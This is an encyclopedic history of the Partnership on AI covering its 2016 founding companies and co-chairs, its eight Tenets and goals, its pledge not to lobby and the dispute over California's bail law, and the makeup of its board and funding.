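# The founding of the Partnership on AI: companies, co-chairs and early aims

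## The companies and people who founded it

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit through which technology companies, universities, charities and campaign groups study the social effects of artificial intelligence and recommend good practice to the people who build it. Its full name is the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google (with its London subsidiary DeepMind) announced it on 28 September 2016 at the New York headquarters of Watson, IBM's AI business. In a joint press release, which TelecomTV carried as *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the companies promised to advance public understanding of AI and develop best practices for the field. Each would contribute money and research resources, and they would share leadership with people from outside the industry. They also said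 that PAI did not intend to lobby governments.

On that day, PAI consisted of little more than this agreement, a website and eight statements of principle called the Tenets. The companies had not yet named any outside board members. PAI still had no executive director in May 2017, as Xconomy reported in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017).

### The field in 2016

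Deep learning had transformed AI in the five years before the launch. The method trains neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, to find patterns in large amounts of data, so engineers do not have to write the rules by hand. In *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, a Fortune magazine report, Parloff (2016) credited deep learning with the recent leaps in machine translation, image recognition and speech recognition. In March 2016 a DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one. Investors put over $1 billion into AI start-ups in a single quarter of that year, then a record, according to figures Parloff cited from the research firm CB Insights.

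The founding companies agreed to cooperate on ethics while selling rival products that depended on AI. Amazon had its voice assistant Alexa, Microsoft had Cortana and Google had Google Now, while Apple, which was still outside the group, had Siri. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who became one of PAI's first two co-chairs, said in an interview for Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) that a company with slightly better algorithms "gets a lot more attention and eyeballs". He said this pushes the whole industry to work faster. The day after the partnership's launch, Microsoft announced a new AI group of 5,000 people.

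Public interest and unease had both grown along with the technology. Horvitz and Ethan Fast, a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed 30 years of New York Times articles on AI. They found that coverage had increased sharply since 2009 and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but that worries about ethics, jobs and loss of control had grown in recent years. The Christian Science Monitor article *Why tech giants are forming an AI coalition* illustrated the worry about jobs with former US labour secretary Robert Reich's comparison of Kodak, which employed 145,000 people at its peak in 1988, with Instagram, which had 13 employees and 30 million customers when Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

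Some AI systems had also plainly failed. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, began posting offensive messages within a day. In May of that year a Tesla driver died in Florida when neither he nor the car's Autopilot system detected a tractor-trailer in time. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, was prominent among those who feared losing control of AI altogether. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, and that December he co-founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that aimed to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity.

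### From private talks to a public launch

In WGBH's *Tech giants team up to tackle the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2016), IBM's Guruduth Banavar told the American broadcaster NPR that the companies had been informally discussing something like the partnership "for many years". eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) gave a shorter history, in which research scientists at the five companies had held several conversations over the previous year or so and began to discuss setting up a nonprofit during 2016.

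News of the talks came out on 1 September, four weeks before the launch, in Markoff's (2016) New York Times article *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. People close to the negotiations, who were not authorised to speak publicly, described a memorandum circulating among the companies and a tentative plan to announce the still unnamed organisation in mid-September. DeepMind's request to take part separately from Google remained unresolved. According to the article, the new body was modelled on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and non-governmental organisations work together on freedom of expression and privacy. The intention to include non-profit groups therefore predates the launch, although the accounts of the drafting mention only companies.

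Two days later, Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the harms of algorithms, criticized the secrecy in *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She objected that unnamed insiders at enormously powerful companies were deciding among themselves what counts as benefit and harm, who gets harmed and how to measure it, and she argued that the discussion should have been public from the start. Her complaint was a fair description of the process up to that point. The companies promised that PAI would publish its work and the details of its discussions and meetings, eWeek reported.

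Horvitz later told Xconomy a little about how the companies wrote the Tenets. He had felt empowered to make decisions on Microsoft's behalf, but as drafts went back and forth he could tell that other companies were reviewing them at different levels. He sensed "some legal review going on about the implications of the words for business". He did not think anyone felt the final wording was a compromise. Horvitz was one of the negotiators, however, and his view does not show what the lawyers took out.

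### The reasons given and the reasons imputed

Horvitz's main argument was that research on the social effects of AI had fallen behind the technology. He gave the example of engineers who train classifiers on data with hidden biases, which often nobody notices until the system has treated someone badly. Another was a doctor who may want to know why software has flagged a patient as high-risk, when such systems were far better at reaching conclusions than at explaining them. Companies had no agreed practice for these cases, and Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), told NPR that they had already had to "make up their own best practices". In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) argued more broadly on behalf of DeepMind that whether AI fulfils its potential depends on public engagement,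 transparency and ethical discussion as well as on the quality of the algorithms.

On a conference call with reporters on launch day, Horvitz said that recent exaggeration about the threats from AI had become an "echo chamber of anxiety", and that this was also one of the factors that had pushed him and his colleagues to form the nonprofit. Statt reported the remark in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI* for the technology site The Verge.

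Parloff wrote in Fortune that the partnership appeared to be aimed, at least in part, at "dispelling and defusing public concerns". Four months later, also in Fortune, Vanian (2017) described the commercial interest more directly in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, writing that the companies were competitors but all stood to gain from combating negative attitudes to AI. The companies had been fairly open about this interest. Horvitz had said much the same on the call, and Ralf Herbrich of Amazon wrote in his launch statement that PAI would help to "improve customer trust".

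The main disagreement was over which fears about AI to address and which to correct as mistaken. Parloff thought the fear of job losses was rational, but that the fear of machines escaping human control was irrational, or at least premature. The founders made a similar distinction. In a 2017 welcome letter to prospective members, Horvitz and Suleyman called questions about jobs "understandable" and conceded that nobody knew how widely the wealth from AI would spread. They also listed safety and trustworthiness among the concerns, but didn't mention superintelligence. Kambhampati said he hoped PAI would focus on practical, short-term problems rather than doomsday scenarios.

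It is less clear whether fear of regulation motivated the companies. Markoff reported that people in the industry worried that regulators would impose rules, and that the companies were therefore trying to create a framework for a "self-policing organization". The same day, a Stanford University panel released a report concluding that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, since AI is not any one thing. The panel was part of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term project that Horvitz funds. At the launch, however, no founder named regulation as a motive. Horvitz said that PAI was open to working with public agencies, and he told Xconomy that its research might help regulators find the specific uses of AI where rules were appropriate. When reporters asked whether the companies meant to govern the field themselves, Suleyman replied that they were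 "not here to serve those kinds of functions". He said they wanted to learn from one another what was working and what was not.

In a public lecture, *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance*, Horvitz (2022) classified PAI as corporate self-regulation "with sharing of best practices". This is consistent with Suleyman's denial if self-regulation means only that companies agree on norms that nobody enforces. In that case, Markoff's informants described the project accurately in 2016, and Suleyman was denying only that PAI had the power to enforce norms, which it never had.

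### The co-chairs and their colleagues

Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman led PAI at the launch as interim co-chairs. Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond and holds a medical degree and a doctorate from Stanford. He had worked on the long-term prospects of AI well before the subject was fashionable. Around 2009, as president of the AAAI, he organised a study in which AI researchers assessed the likelihood of superintelligence, meaning machines more capable than people. The New York Times reported the results on its front page.

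Suleyman came from the business side of the field. He co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and headed its work on practical applications. He also built up its health division to about 100 people, according to Fortune (2019). The division's first product was Streams, an app to help doctors spot patients at risk of acute kidney injury. Suleyman helped launch the Partnership, whose Tenets include the protection of privacy, in September 2016. Ten months later, in July 2017, the British data protection regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital, had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records for Streams. Suleyman apologised.

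Four other researchers represented the companies, according to Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*:

- Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, directed AI research at Facebook.
- Francesca Rossi worked on AI ethics at IBM and advised the Future of Life Institute, the charity that Musk had supported.
- Ralf Herbrich was Amazon's director of machine learning.
- Greg Corrado, a senior scientist at Google, had co-founded its deep-learning team, Google Brain.

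The founders do not seem to have defined "interim" publicly. It probably meant that the two men would hold the post until a full board, with members from outside the companies, could take over. PAI named that board on 27 January 2017 and scheduled its first meeting for 3 February. Between those dates, Gershgorn's *A massive AI partnership is tapping civil rights and economic experts* still described Horvitz as interim co-chair.

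Horvitz then became chair of the board and stayed until October 2023, when the Partnership on AI (2023) announced that Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research, would succeed him. Horvitz kept a seat as Chair Emeritus. The Partnership on AI did not appoint a chair from outside the founding companies until 2026, when it chose Jatin Aythora of the BBC.

Suleyman was not on the January 2017 board. Google and DeepMind shared one seat, which went to Corrado, although Parloff had reported in September that DeepMind would supply Google's representative. Suleyman stayed involved with PAI, welcoming the new trustees on Twitter the same day and signing the 2017 welcome letter as "Founding Co-Chair". He later joined the board, and the tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* list him as a director for both 2017 and 2018. The 2017 list does not show when he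 joined, because it also includes two people whom PAI appointed only in November 2018. Partnership on AI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* (2020), published that February, reports that Thore Graepel of DeepMind took over "Mustafa Suleyman's DeepMind seat".

By then Suleyman had left DeepMind. He had gone on leave in the summer of 2019, and in December SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that he would move to Google in the new year. He later co-founded the start-up Inflection and then, according to Constellation Research, became chief executive of Microsoft AI, which put both of PAI's first chairs at the same company.

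### Who counts as a founder

In the September 2016 press release, a "founding member" was a company that contributed money and research resources and shared in the leadership. Apple, which was not among the five companies at the launch, received the same title four months later. PAI justified this in a statement on 27 January 2017 by saying that Apple had been "involved and collaborating" since before the first announcement (MacDailyNews, *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group*, 2017).

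There are two accounts of why Apple joined late. Jenny Murphy, a company representative, told TechNewsWorld in *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership* that Apple had contributed to the memorandum of understanding and the Tenets but could not formalise its membership in time. Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* reported that the others had asked Apple to join from the outset and that it had refused, but gave no source for the refusal. Statt had written on launch day that Apple was in talks and had not yet decided, which sounds more like hesitation than unfinished paperwork. Both accounts may be true, since Apple could have contributed to the documents and still declined to join at first.

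Hesitation about joining PAI would have been consistent with Apple's long-standing ban on its AI researchers publishing. In November 2016 LeCun said that a company which forbids scientists to talk about their work will "basically ruin their career". Apple's policy was already changing. That autumn it had hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University as its first director of AI research, and he soon announced that its researchers could publish. Tom Gruber, who led advanced development of Siri and took Apple's seat on PAI's board, said the company was joining because an active role would benefit Apple, its customers and the industry. Apple liked to distinguish itself from its rivals on privacy, and Gruber said it wanted to help advance AI "while protecting the privacy and security of consumers".

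Sources differ on whether Google and its subsidiary DeepMind were one founder or two. DeepMind asked to take part separately, but was not consistently treated as separate. The press release joined the two names with a slash and counted them as one company, yet each sent its own representative to the launch group. In May 2017 Xconomy listed them separately among seven founding partners. Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018) again combined them as "Google/DeepMind" and counted six founders. A board list that the Partnership on AI published some years later gives Corrado a seat for Google and Graepel another for DeepMind. The organisation's tenth-anniversary page, *Progress Through Partnership* (2026), credits its founding to five companies, which do not include Apple or DeepMind.

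The totals differ because "founding member" is a class of membership, with duties and a seat on the board, that PAI could give to a company that joined later. Five companies announced PAI, and Apple had helped with the text. With Apple, six companies were founding members from January 2017.

OpenAI was never in this class. It was absent from the launch, although Statt reported that PAI had already begun discussions with it. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, received one of the six independent seats on the January 2017 board. Gershgorn reported that the new directors' organisations had not yet formally joined at that point. By May, PAI counted OpenAI, which competed with DeepMind and Google Brain in research, among its existing non-profit Partners, alongside the AAAI and the American Civil Liberties Union.

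## What it set out to do: the tenets, the goals and the pledge not to lobby

PAI attributes the same eight Tenets to all its members, whether they founded it or joined later. Partnership on AI's *Tenets* gives the full text. In paraphrase:

1. Members will seek to spread the benefits of AI to as many people as possible.
2. They will educate the public and listen to it, ask for feedback on PAI's work and answer questions.
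3. They are committed to open research and discussion on the ethical, social, economic and legal effects of AI.
4. They believe that AI research and development should be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in the outcome.
5. They will engage with the business community and include its representatives, so that PAI understands the concerns of particular industries.
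6. They will work to maximise the benefits of AI and address its challenges by:
   - (a) working to protect people's privacy and security;
   - (b) striving to understand and respect the interests of everyone whom AI may affect;
   - (c) working to keep AI researchers and engineers socially responsible and alert to their influence on society;
   - (d) ensuring that AI is robust, reliable and trustworthy and operates within secure constraints;
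   - (e) opposing AI that would breach human rights or international conventions, and encouraging safeguards and harmless technologies.
7. They believe that people should be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate.
8. They strive for a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

Most of these are promises to try, so a company that seeks, strives or works towards a result and fails has still kept its word. The Tenets on accountability and interpretability only state a belief. The firmest promises are that members will talk to the public and include business in the conversation. Tenet 6(d) refers to "ensuring" that AI is robust, but in the opening line of Tenet 6 members promise only to "work to" address the challenges of AI.

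Only 6(e) names something that members oppose. It also refers to standards from outside PAI, so a lawyer could in principle judge whether a particular use of AI falls under it. But opposing a use does not commit a member to refusing to sell AI for it. The founders did not say which conventions they meant, or what a Partner should do when the product is another Partner's, as later happened with facial recognition.

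The Tenets contain no deadline, no test of compliance and no sanction, and PAI added none when it later described its aims more fully to Congress and on its website. This mattered as early as July 2017, in the case of DeepMind and the Royal Free's patient records. Tenet 6(a) covers privacy, but the Tenets gave PAI no way to decide whether DeepMind, one of its founding companies, had complied.

### From three goals to four

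PAI began with three purposes, which Conn quoted the day after the launch: to study and formulate best practices, to advance public understanding of AI, and to serve as an open platform for discussion. In April 2018 its first executive director, Terah Lyons, listed four in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The added goal, in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), was to find and encourage "aspirational efforts" to use AI for social benefit, including applications that neither universities nor companies were exploring.

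A copy of PAI's website from April 2017 already lists all four goals, so PAI did not add this one for Congress. The goal fits the welcome letter on the same site, in which the co-chairs, Horvitz and Suleyman, wrote that they had designed PAI partly to put more effort into using AI for health, transport, education and science. This goal was about promoting AI, whereas the original purposes were about handling it responsibly and explaining it.

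The other goals had grown by then. The goal of providing a platform for discussion now included a promise to ensure that participants had the "knowledge, resources, and overall capacity" to take part fully. Keeping that promise would cost money, since small charities can rarely spare staff for unpaid committee work. The goal on best practices now covered "containment" and "safety", neither of which was in the launch press release.

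PAI divided its subject matter into six Thematic Pillars, which Partnership on AI's *About Us* page sets out:

- **Safety-Critical AI** covers fields where mistakes can cost lives.
- **Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI** deals with hidden bias in data and with systems that cannot explain their conclusions.
- **AI, Labor, and the Economy** concerns lost jobs, new kinds of work and the distribution of the gains.
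- **Collaborations Between People and AI Systems** is about tools that support human judgement, such as aids to diagnosis or driving.
- **Social and Societal Influences of AI** takes in privacy, democracy, criminal justice and the manipulation of opinion.
- **AI and Social Good** is for projects in areas such as education, housing and public health, some of them "moonshots".

### What "safety" meant

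In its first Pillar, PAI used "safety-critical" in the older engineering sense, not to mean advanced systems that escape human control, a concern in later debates about AI safety. Its examples were health care and transport, where it hoped AI would prevent "thousands of needless deaths". It worried that tools which supplement or replace human decisions might be unsafe, or might conflict with the ethics and preferences of the people they affect.

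The Tenets, goals and Pillars do not mention superintelligence or loss of control, but a few phrases come close. One is "secure constraints" in 6(d). Another is "containment", which researchers use to mean keeping an advanced system within limits its operators have set. The Pillar on collaboration also calls for systems that work with people "to resolve uncertainties about human goals", a problem in research on aligning AI with what people want. PAI did not explain any of these phrases, and they all have more modest readings (a secure constraint could be a speed limit on a warehouse robot).

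Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about losing control of AI, supplied an endorsement for PAI's website. In it, he welcomed a forum for sharing best practices but did not mention loss of control. His Future of Humanity Institute became a Partner in May 2017.

PAI's understanding of safety has since widened. In 2023 it published guidance on safely deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. In 2025 the MacArthur Foundation's grants page *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* still listed "Safety Critical AI" among PAI's five programmes, along with the Pillars on fairness and labour. The menu on PAI's website in 2026 instead lists "AI Safety", as well as "Public Policy", which was not an original Pillar.

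### What became of the first initiatives

After a two-day retreat in Chicago, the board announced four initiatives in May 2017. The Partnership on AI would set up working groups on particular topics and industries, and a Civil Society Fellowship for people at non-profits who wanted to work on AI. It would also create a series of "AI Grand Challenges" on long-term social problems and a best-paper award across several academic conferences.

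Lyons told Congress that by April 2018 PAI had more than 50 member organisations, and that over 120 of their representatives had joined three working groups, on labour, on safety-critical AI, and on fairness, transparency and accountability. The timeline that PAI published for its tenth anniversary lists a fourth group, on social and societal influences, under 2018. All four groups were organised by topic rather than by industry.

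The fellowship is harder to trace. Eleven months after the announcement, Lyons did not mention it, but said that PAI was developing "a full program of support and capacity-building" for civil society organisations. That program would have been broader than a fellowship, but it was still at an early planning stage.

Neither the paper award nor the grand challenges appear in Lyons's testimony or in the anniversary timeline. The closest thing to a grand challenge in the timeline is the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019, a contest to build software that spots faked video, which began PAI's work on media. Most of the other entries are guidance and reference material. PAI launched a database of AI failures in 2020, and DeepMind adopted its recommendations on hiring data workers in 2022. PAI has therefore done much more to develop best practices than to foster ambitious projects for social benefit.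 The two initiatives that would have served the latter goal most directly seem to have lapsed.

### The pledge not to lobby

In the launch press release, the companies wrote that PAI "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". They did not define lobbying, but American tax law defines it narrowly, as trying to influence legislation, and generally excludes non-partisan research. The law allows a charity with PAI's legal status to lobby as long as this is not a substantial part of its work. The pledge was stricter because it ruled out lobbying altogether and covered policymaking bodies of every kind.

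The pledge not to lobby was only a statement of intent, and it applied only to PAI. The member companies kept what Xconomy called "plenty of lobbying clout individually".

Lyons changed the wording when she testified. She said PAI "is not a lobbying organization" but intended to be "a resource to policymakers" by conducting research and exploring the consequences of AI systems and of policies on them. PAI's website carried almost the same answer until at least about 2021. This assurance is weaker than the original, because an organisation that mainly does research can still occasionally lobby for a change in the law.

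### The California bail law

The pledge came under strain within months of her testimony. In August 2018 California enacted Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), which would have abolished cash bail, the system in which defendants pay to stay out of jail until trial. Courts would have relied more on risk assessment tools, statistical models that use information such as a defendant's age and criminal record to score how likely that person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The law required the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to address implicit bias in the tools.

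That November, PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a collective statement to the Council. "We believe there is room to impact this legislation," they wrote. Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab (a PAI Partner), quoted the request in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), which describes the dispute.

Ochigame and three colleagues objected in December. Their research had led them to oppose the tools outright, and they did not believe technical adjustments could make the tools fair. The tools typically learn from records of arrests, convictions and imprisonment, which Ochigame considered poor evidence of how an individual will behave. A coalition of campaign groups added that these records reflect the racial disparities of past policing.

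PAI's draft instead set out "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", such as checks for sampling bias, training for users and evaluation after deployment. One colleague complained that the draft would "validate" the tools by treating the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another called the statement weak and feared it would lend the tools legitimacy. The researchers urged Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, to leave PAI. Ito shared some of their frustration and wrote privately to a hedge fund manager that "they water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed.

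The staff revised the text, noting in the final version that many experts inside and outside PAI thought a court could never justly detain someone on a risk score alone, "without an individualized hearing". Ochigame called this a "meek concession", and an easy one because none of the major companies in PAI sold tools for pretrial decisions. It was also cautious, since PAI attributed the view to experts and did not adopt it.

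Ochigame accepted that PAI might not meet the legal threshold for registering as a lobbyist, which could require, for example, trying to sway the votes of individual officials, but thought it mattered more that PAI had "certainly sought to influence legislation". Lyons drew the line by the kind of work involved. She argued that research on AI policy is a resource for policymakers and does not become lobbying just because they use it.

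PAI was probably within the law, because S.B. 10 had already passed and tax law does not usually treat comments on a court body's rules as an attempt to influence legislation. But PAI had also pledged not to lobby. The Judicial Council makes policy, and PAI's staff were gathering signatories' views for the stated purpose of affecting how a law turned out. That looks like lobbying in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the advice was good.

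### The 2019 report on risk assessment tools

PAI expanded the work into its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which it published on 26 April 2019. PAI staff wrote the report with suggestions or text from some 30 to 40 Partners. It listed ten requirements, most of them unmet, that jurisdictions should address before using the tools any further. One was that training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict, and another was openness about the data and algorithms.

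PAI now stated as a general principle that courts should not detain people based on the tools alone. A few months earlier, it had only attributed a similar view to experts. It thought that using the tools to release people automatically might be reasonable.

An "overwhelming majority" of the experts whom the Partnership on AI consulted agreed that existing tools were not ready to help detain defendants without an individual hearing, but they disagreed on whether better tools ever could be. Eckersley, who worked on the project at PAI, confirms this split in a note on his personal website, *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*.

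In the report, PAI partly answers the charge that it was legitimising the tools. It considered several standards for judging them, including whether they are fairer than judges acting without them. In its discussions, members widely thought the most appropriate standard was whether the tools improve on other possible reforms of the justice system. A state that applied this standard might well decide to buy no tool, so PAI was no longer treating the problem as merely technical.

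Other evidence favours the critics. In its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), the Partnership on AI still advertised "minimum requirements for responsible deployment". Four days later, Arnold Ventures, a leading promoter of pretrial risk assessment, agreed with PAI's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). This ready endorsement suggests that Arnold Ventures did not see the list as much of a threat to the tools.

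The topic was also comfortable for the founding companies. VentureBeat's *Algorithms aren't ready to automate pretrial bail hearings* called the report one of PAI's first public, declarative actions and noted that facial recognition software from Microsoft and Amazon had been attracting more headlines. Alice Xiang, a researcher at PAI, said that PAI chose pretrial bail deliberately.

In 2020 PAI took a harder line and published a paper arguing against any use of PATTERN, a risk assessment tool that the US government was using to help decide which federal prisoners to send home during the COVID-19 pandemic. That November, California's voters rejected S.B. 10 in a referendum, and the law never took effect.

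### Policy work in the open

The Partnership on AI says it entered "the policy sphere" in 2023, five years after the California statement. That year it held its first Policy Forum, in New York, formed a policy steering committee and took part in discussions at Bletchley Park, where the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, lists "policy recommendations" among its activities and a senior managing director of public policy among its staff.

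The Partnership on AI's most substantial policy work so far concerned the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who do not sign it are still bound by the Act but may show in other ways that they comply, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explained. PAI reported in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that it had contributed to all four drafting working groups and commented in writing on several drafts. It also wrote that the final text reflected most of its recommendations, but nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop the code, so it is hard to know whose comments made the difference.

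PAI asked for the code to go further, with more guidance on evaluations by outside experts, legal protection for those experts, and more public disclosure about models. These do not seem like changes a company would want, but they fit a pattern Ochigame described in 2019, in which the technology industry accepts moderate rules that require technical adjustments and resists rules that would ban or sharply restrict a product.

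Lyons's phrase "a resource to policymakers" is just broad enough to describe this work, because the EU had opened the process to outside groups and PAI was public about taking part. The work is consistent with the 2016 pledge not to lobby only if "lobby" is defined very narrowly, because PAI was trying to shape guidance that several of its own members would use to show that they were obeying the law.

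### Evidence that members keep their commitments

PAI has not dropped the Tenets. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it credited its community with helping it uphold "the tenets that guide us". In its anniversary plans, it came close to acknowledging what the Tenets lack when it wrote that responsible AI now requires "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept".

On 6 July 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced two projects to provide that evidence. The first, the Global AI Progress Hub, is to be a public tracker where organisations record their actions, progress and results. PAI will run it, starting with its own Partners. The second, an annual *Measures of Progress* report, is meant to assess whether those actions have any effect in the world. PAI calls the report independent, but the working group that guides its methods will include people from PAI's community as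 well as outsiders.

PAI had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), two authors reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to measure how well 13 foundation model developers were documenting the effects of their products. They looked at four practices, including sharing usage information and reporting incidents. This comes closer to a test of compliance than anything in the founding documents, because the two authors checked the documentation themselves.

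The hub, by contrast, will depend on what organisations choose to submit. PAI also plans to organise it around its strategic plan for 2027 to 2031 rather than the Tenets. A company could therefore report plenty of progress without having to show that it had opposed the uses of AI described in Tenet 6(e).

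## How the board and the money were arranged

The Tenets gave PAI no way to enforce its members' commitments, so its freedom to disagree with the founding companies depended on who governed and funded it. Horvitz told Xconomy at the launch that PAI would be a "fiercely independent" nonprofit whose board would balance the companies with people from policy, law, science and society. The companies pledged to fund PAI for several years but did not disclose the amount.

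### A charity and its parts

PAI was legally formed in California in 2017 and is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It pays no income tax on donations, and donors can deduct what they give. In exchange, it must serve a public purpose. Partnership on AI's *2020 Return for PARTAI Open to Public Inspection* (2023) lists its purposes as charitable, educational and scientific. PAI may not back or oppose candidates for public office or operate for the private benefit of its founders or donors, and the law limits how much it may lobby. A trade association, which falls under a different part of the code, can openly promote its members' business interests, an option the companies gave up, at least on paper, when they chose charitable status.

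The board approves PAI's strategy and broad research plans, appoints the executive director and decides on every application to become a Partner. The executive director runs the organisation from day to day with a paid staff; PAI employed 28 people in 2024. Partners supply volunteers for the working groups, and the companies among them donate each year, but most Partners have no seat on the board.

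According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, directors do not decide the content or results of individual projects. PAI says this rule is meant to stop them from dictating findings, even when the findings conflict with "the profit interests of founding companies". Directors still approve the overall research plan, so the rule protects the choice of subject less than it protects a report already under way.

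### Six seats each

Parloff reported that in September 2016 the companies planned a board of ten, with one seat for each of the five founders and five for people from universities and non-profits. The board grew to twelve when Apple joined. PAI named all twelve members in its January 2017 statement, which MacDailyNews reprinted. *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board for Partnership on AI* (Ravipati, 2017) describes the independent members' jobs in more detail.

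| Company directors | Independent directors |
|---|---|
| Greg Corrado, Google/DeepMind | Dario Amodei, research scientist at OpenAI |
| Tom Gruber, Apple | Jason Furman, Peterson Institute for International Economics, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser |
| Ralf Herbrich, Amazon | Subbarao Kambhampati, Arizona State University and president of the AAAI |
| Eric Horvitz, Microsoft | Deirdre Mulligan, University of California, Berkeley |
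| Yann LeCun, Facebook | Carol Rose, American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts |
| Francesca Rossi, IBM | Eric Sears, MacArthur Foundation |

All twelve board members had equal votes. If decisions needed a majority, either the companies or the independents could block a proposal by voting together, but neither group could pass one without at least one vote from the other.

This balance depended on how independent the second group was, and Amodei's independence was the most obviously in doubt. His employer, OpenAI, was building the same kind of technology as the founding companies, and Ravipati listed Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its supporters. But OpenAI was a non-profit, so he counted as a non-profit director. PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations, and the split depends on the legal form of a director's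 employer, not its line of business. Seven of the twelve directors came from organisations developing AI.

Two of those five had milder ties to PAI's founders or its funding. Kambhampati led the AAAI, as Horvitz once had, and Sears worked for a foundation that gave PAI $1 million in 2017. These ties did not disqualify them, but "independent" meant only that the five did not work for a company. Rose was the only director from a campaigning group.

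### Who chooses the directors

The founding companies' board seats belong to the companies. In 2018 the Partnership on AI described their directors as holding "term-limited appointments on behalf of their institutions". When Gruber and LeCun left that year, Apple's seat went to Jerremy Holland and Facebook's to Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of engineering at Facebook. Google and DeepMind share a seat that is meant to rotate between them each year.

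PAI says it "recruited" its first six independent board members but has not explained who did the recruiting. The companies were PAI's only members until January 2017, so they probably had the most influence over the choice.

It is less clear whether the companies have a legal right to appoint their directors. On Form 990, the US tax return for charities, a charity must report whether anyone outside the board can elect or appoint a director, and explain if so. The Partnership on AI gave no such explanation in its return for 2024. The board itself may therefore elect the companies' nominees, which would give the independent directors a chance to refuse one, though there is no public sign that they ever have.

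Independent seats may also have been easier to leave empty. The filings collected by ProPublica list six company directors for 2018 but only three independents (Furman, Rose and Sears). Such lists can be incomplete, as Rose is missing in 2019 and back in 2020. If the 2018 list is right, company directors outnumbered independents two to one in a year when PAI was telling the public that the two sides were equal. The 2022 list has five directors from founding companies, none of them from Amazon, and six from elsewhere.

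### The chair and the later board

Two directors from founding companies, Horvitz and then Holland, chaired PAI for almost its whole first decade. Their votes counted no more than anyone else's, but a chair usually has some influence over what a board discusses. Sears, from the non-profit side, was vice-chair for most of that time. In 2023 PAI replaced him with Jatin Aythora of the BBC and Joelle Pineau of Meta.

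The leadership that the Partnership on AI announced in 2026 is the first with nobody from a founding company. Aythora's vice-chairs are Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab, and Premkumar Natarajan of the bank Capital One. Natarajan had, however, held Amazon's seat a few years earlier, according to Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*.

The board had grown by then. In 2024 the Partnership on AI added six directors, partly to replace Horvitz and Sears and partly as a planned expansion. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* gives a full roster from Holland's time as chair, with 18 directors:

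| Sector | Seats | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Founding companies | 6 | Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft |
| Other companies | 3 | Capital One, Intel, OpenAI |
| Universities | 3 | Brown, Pretoria, Washington |
| Charities, foundations and research institutes | 5 | ACLU, AI Collaborative, Brookings Institution, Ford Foundation, Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation |
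| Public broadcasters | 1 | BBC |

This comes to nine company directors and nine others only if OpenAI counts as a company, whereas it had to count as a non-profit for the 2017 board to balance. PAI was applying its rule consistently, because OpenAI had set up a commercial arm in 2019. More importantly, the founders' share of the board fell from half the seats to a third.

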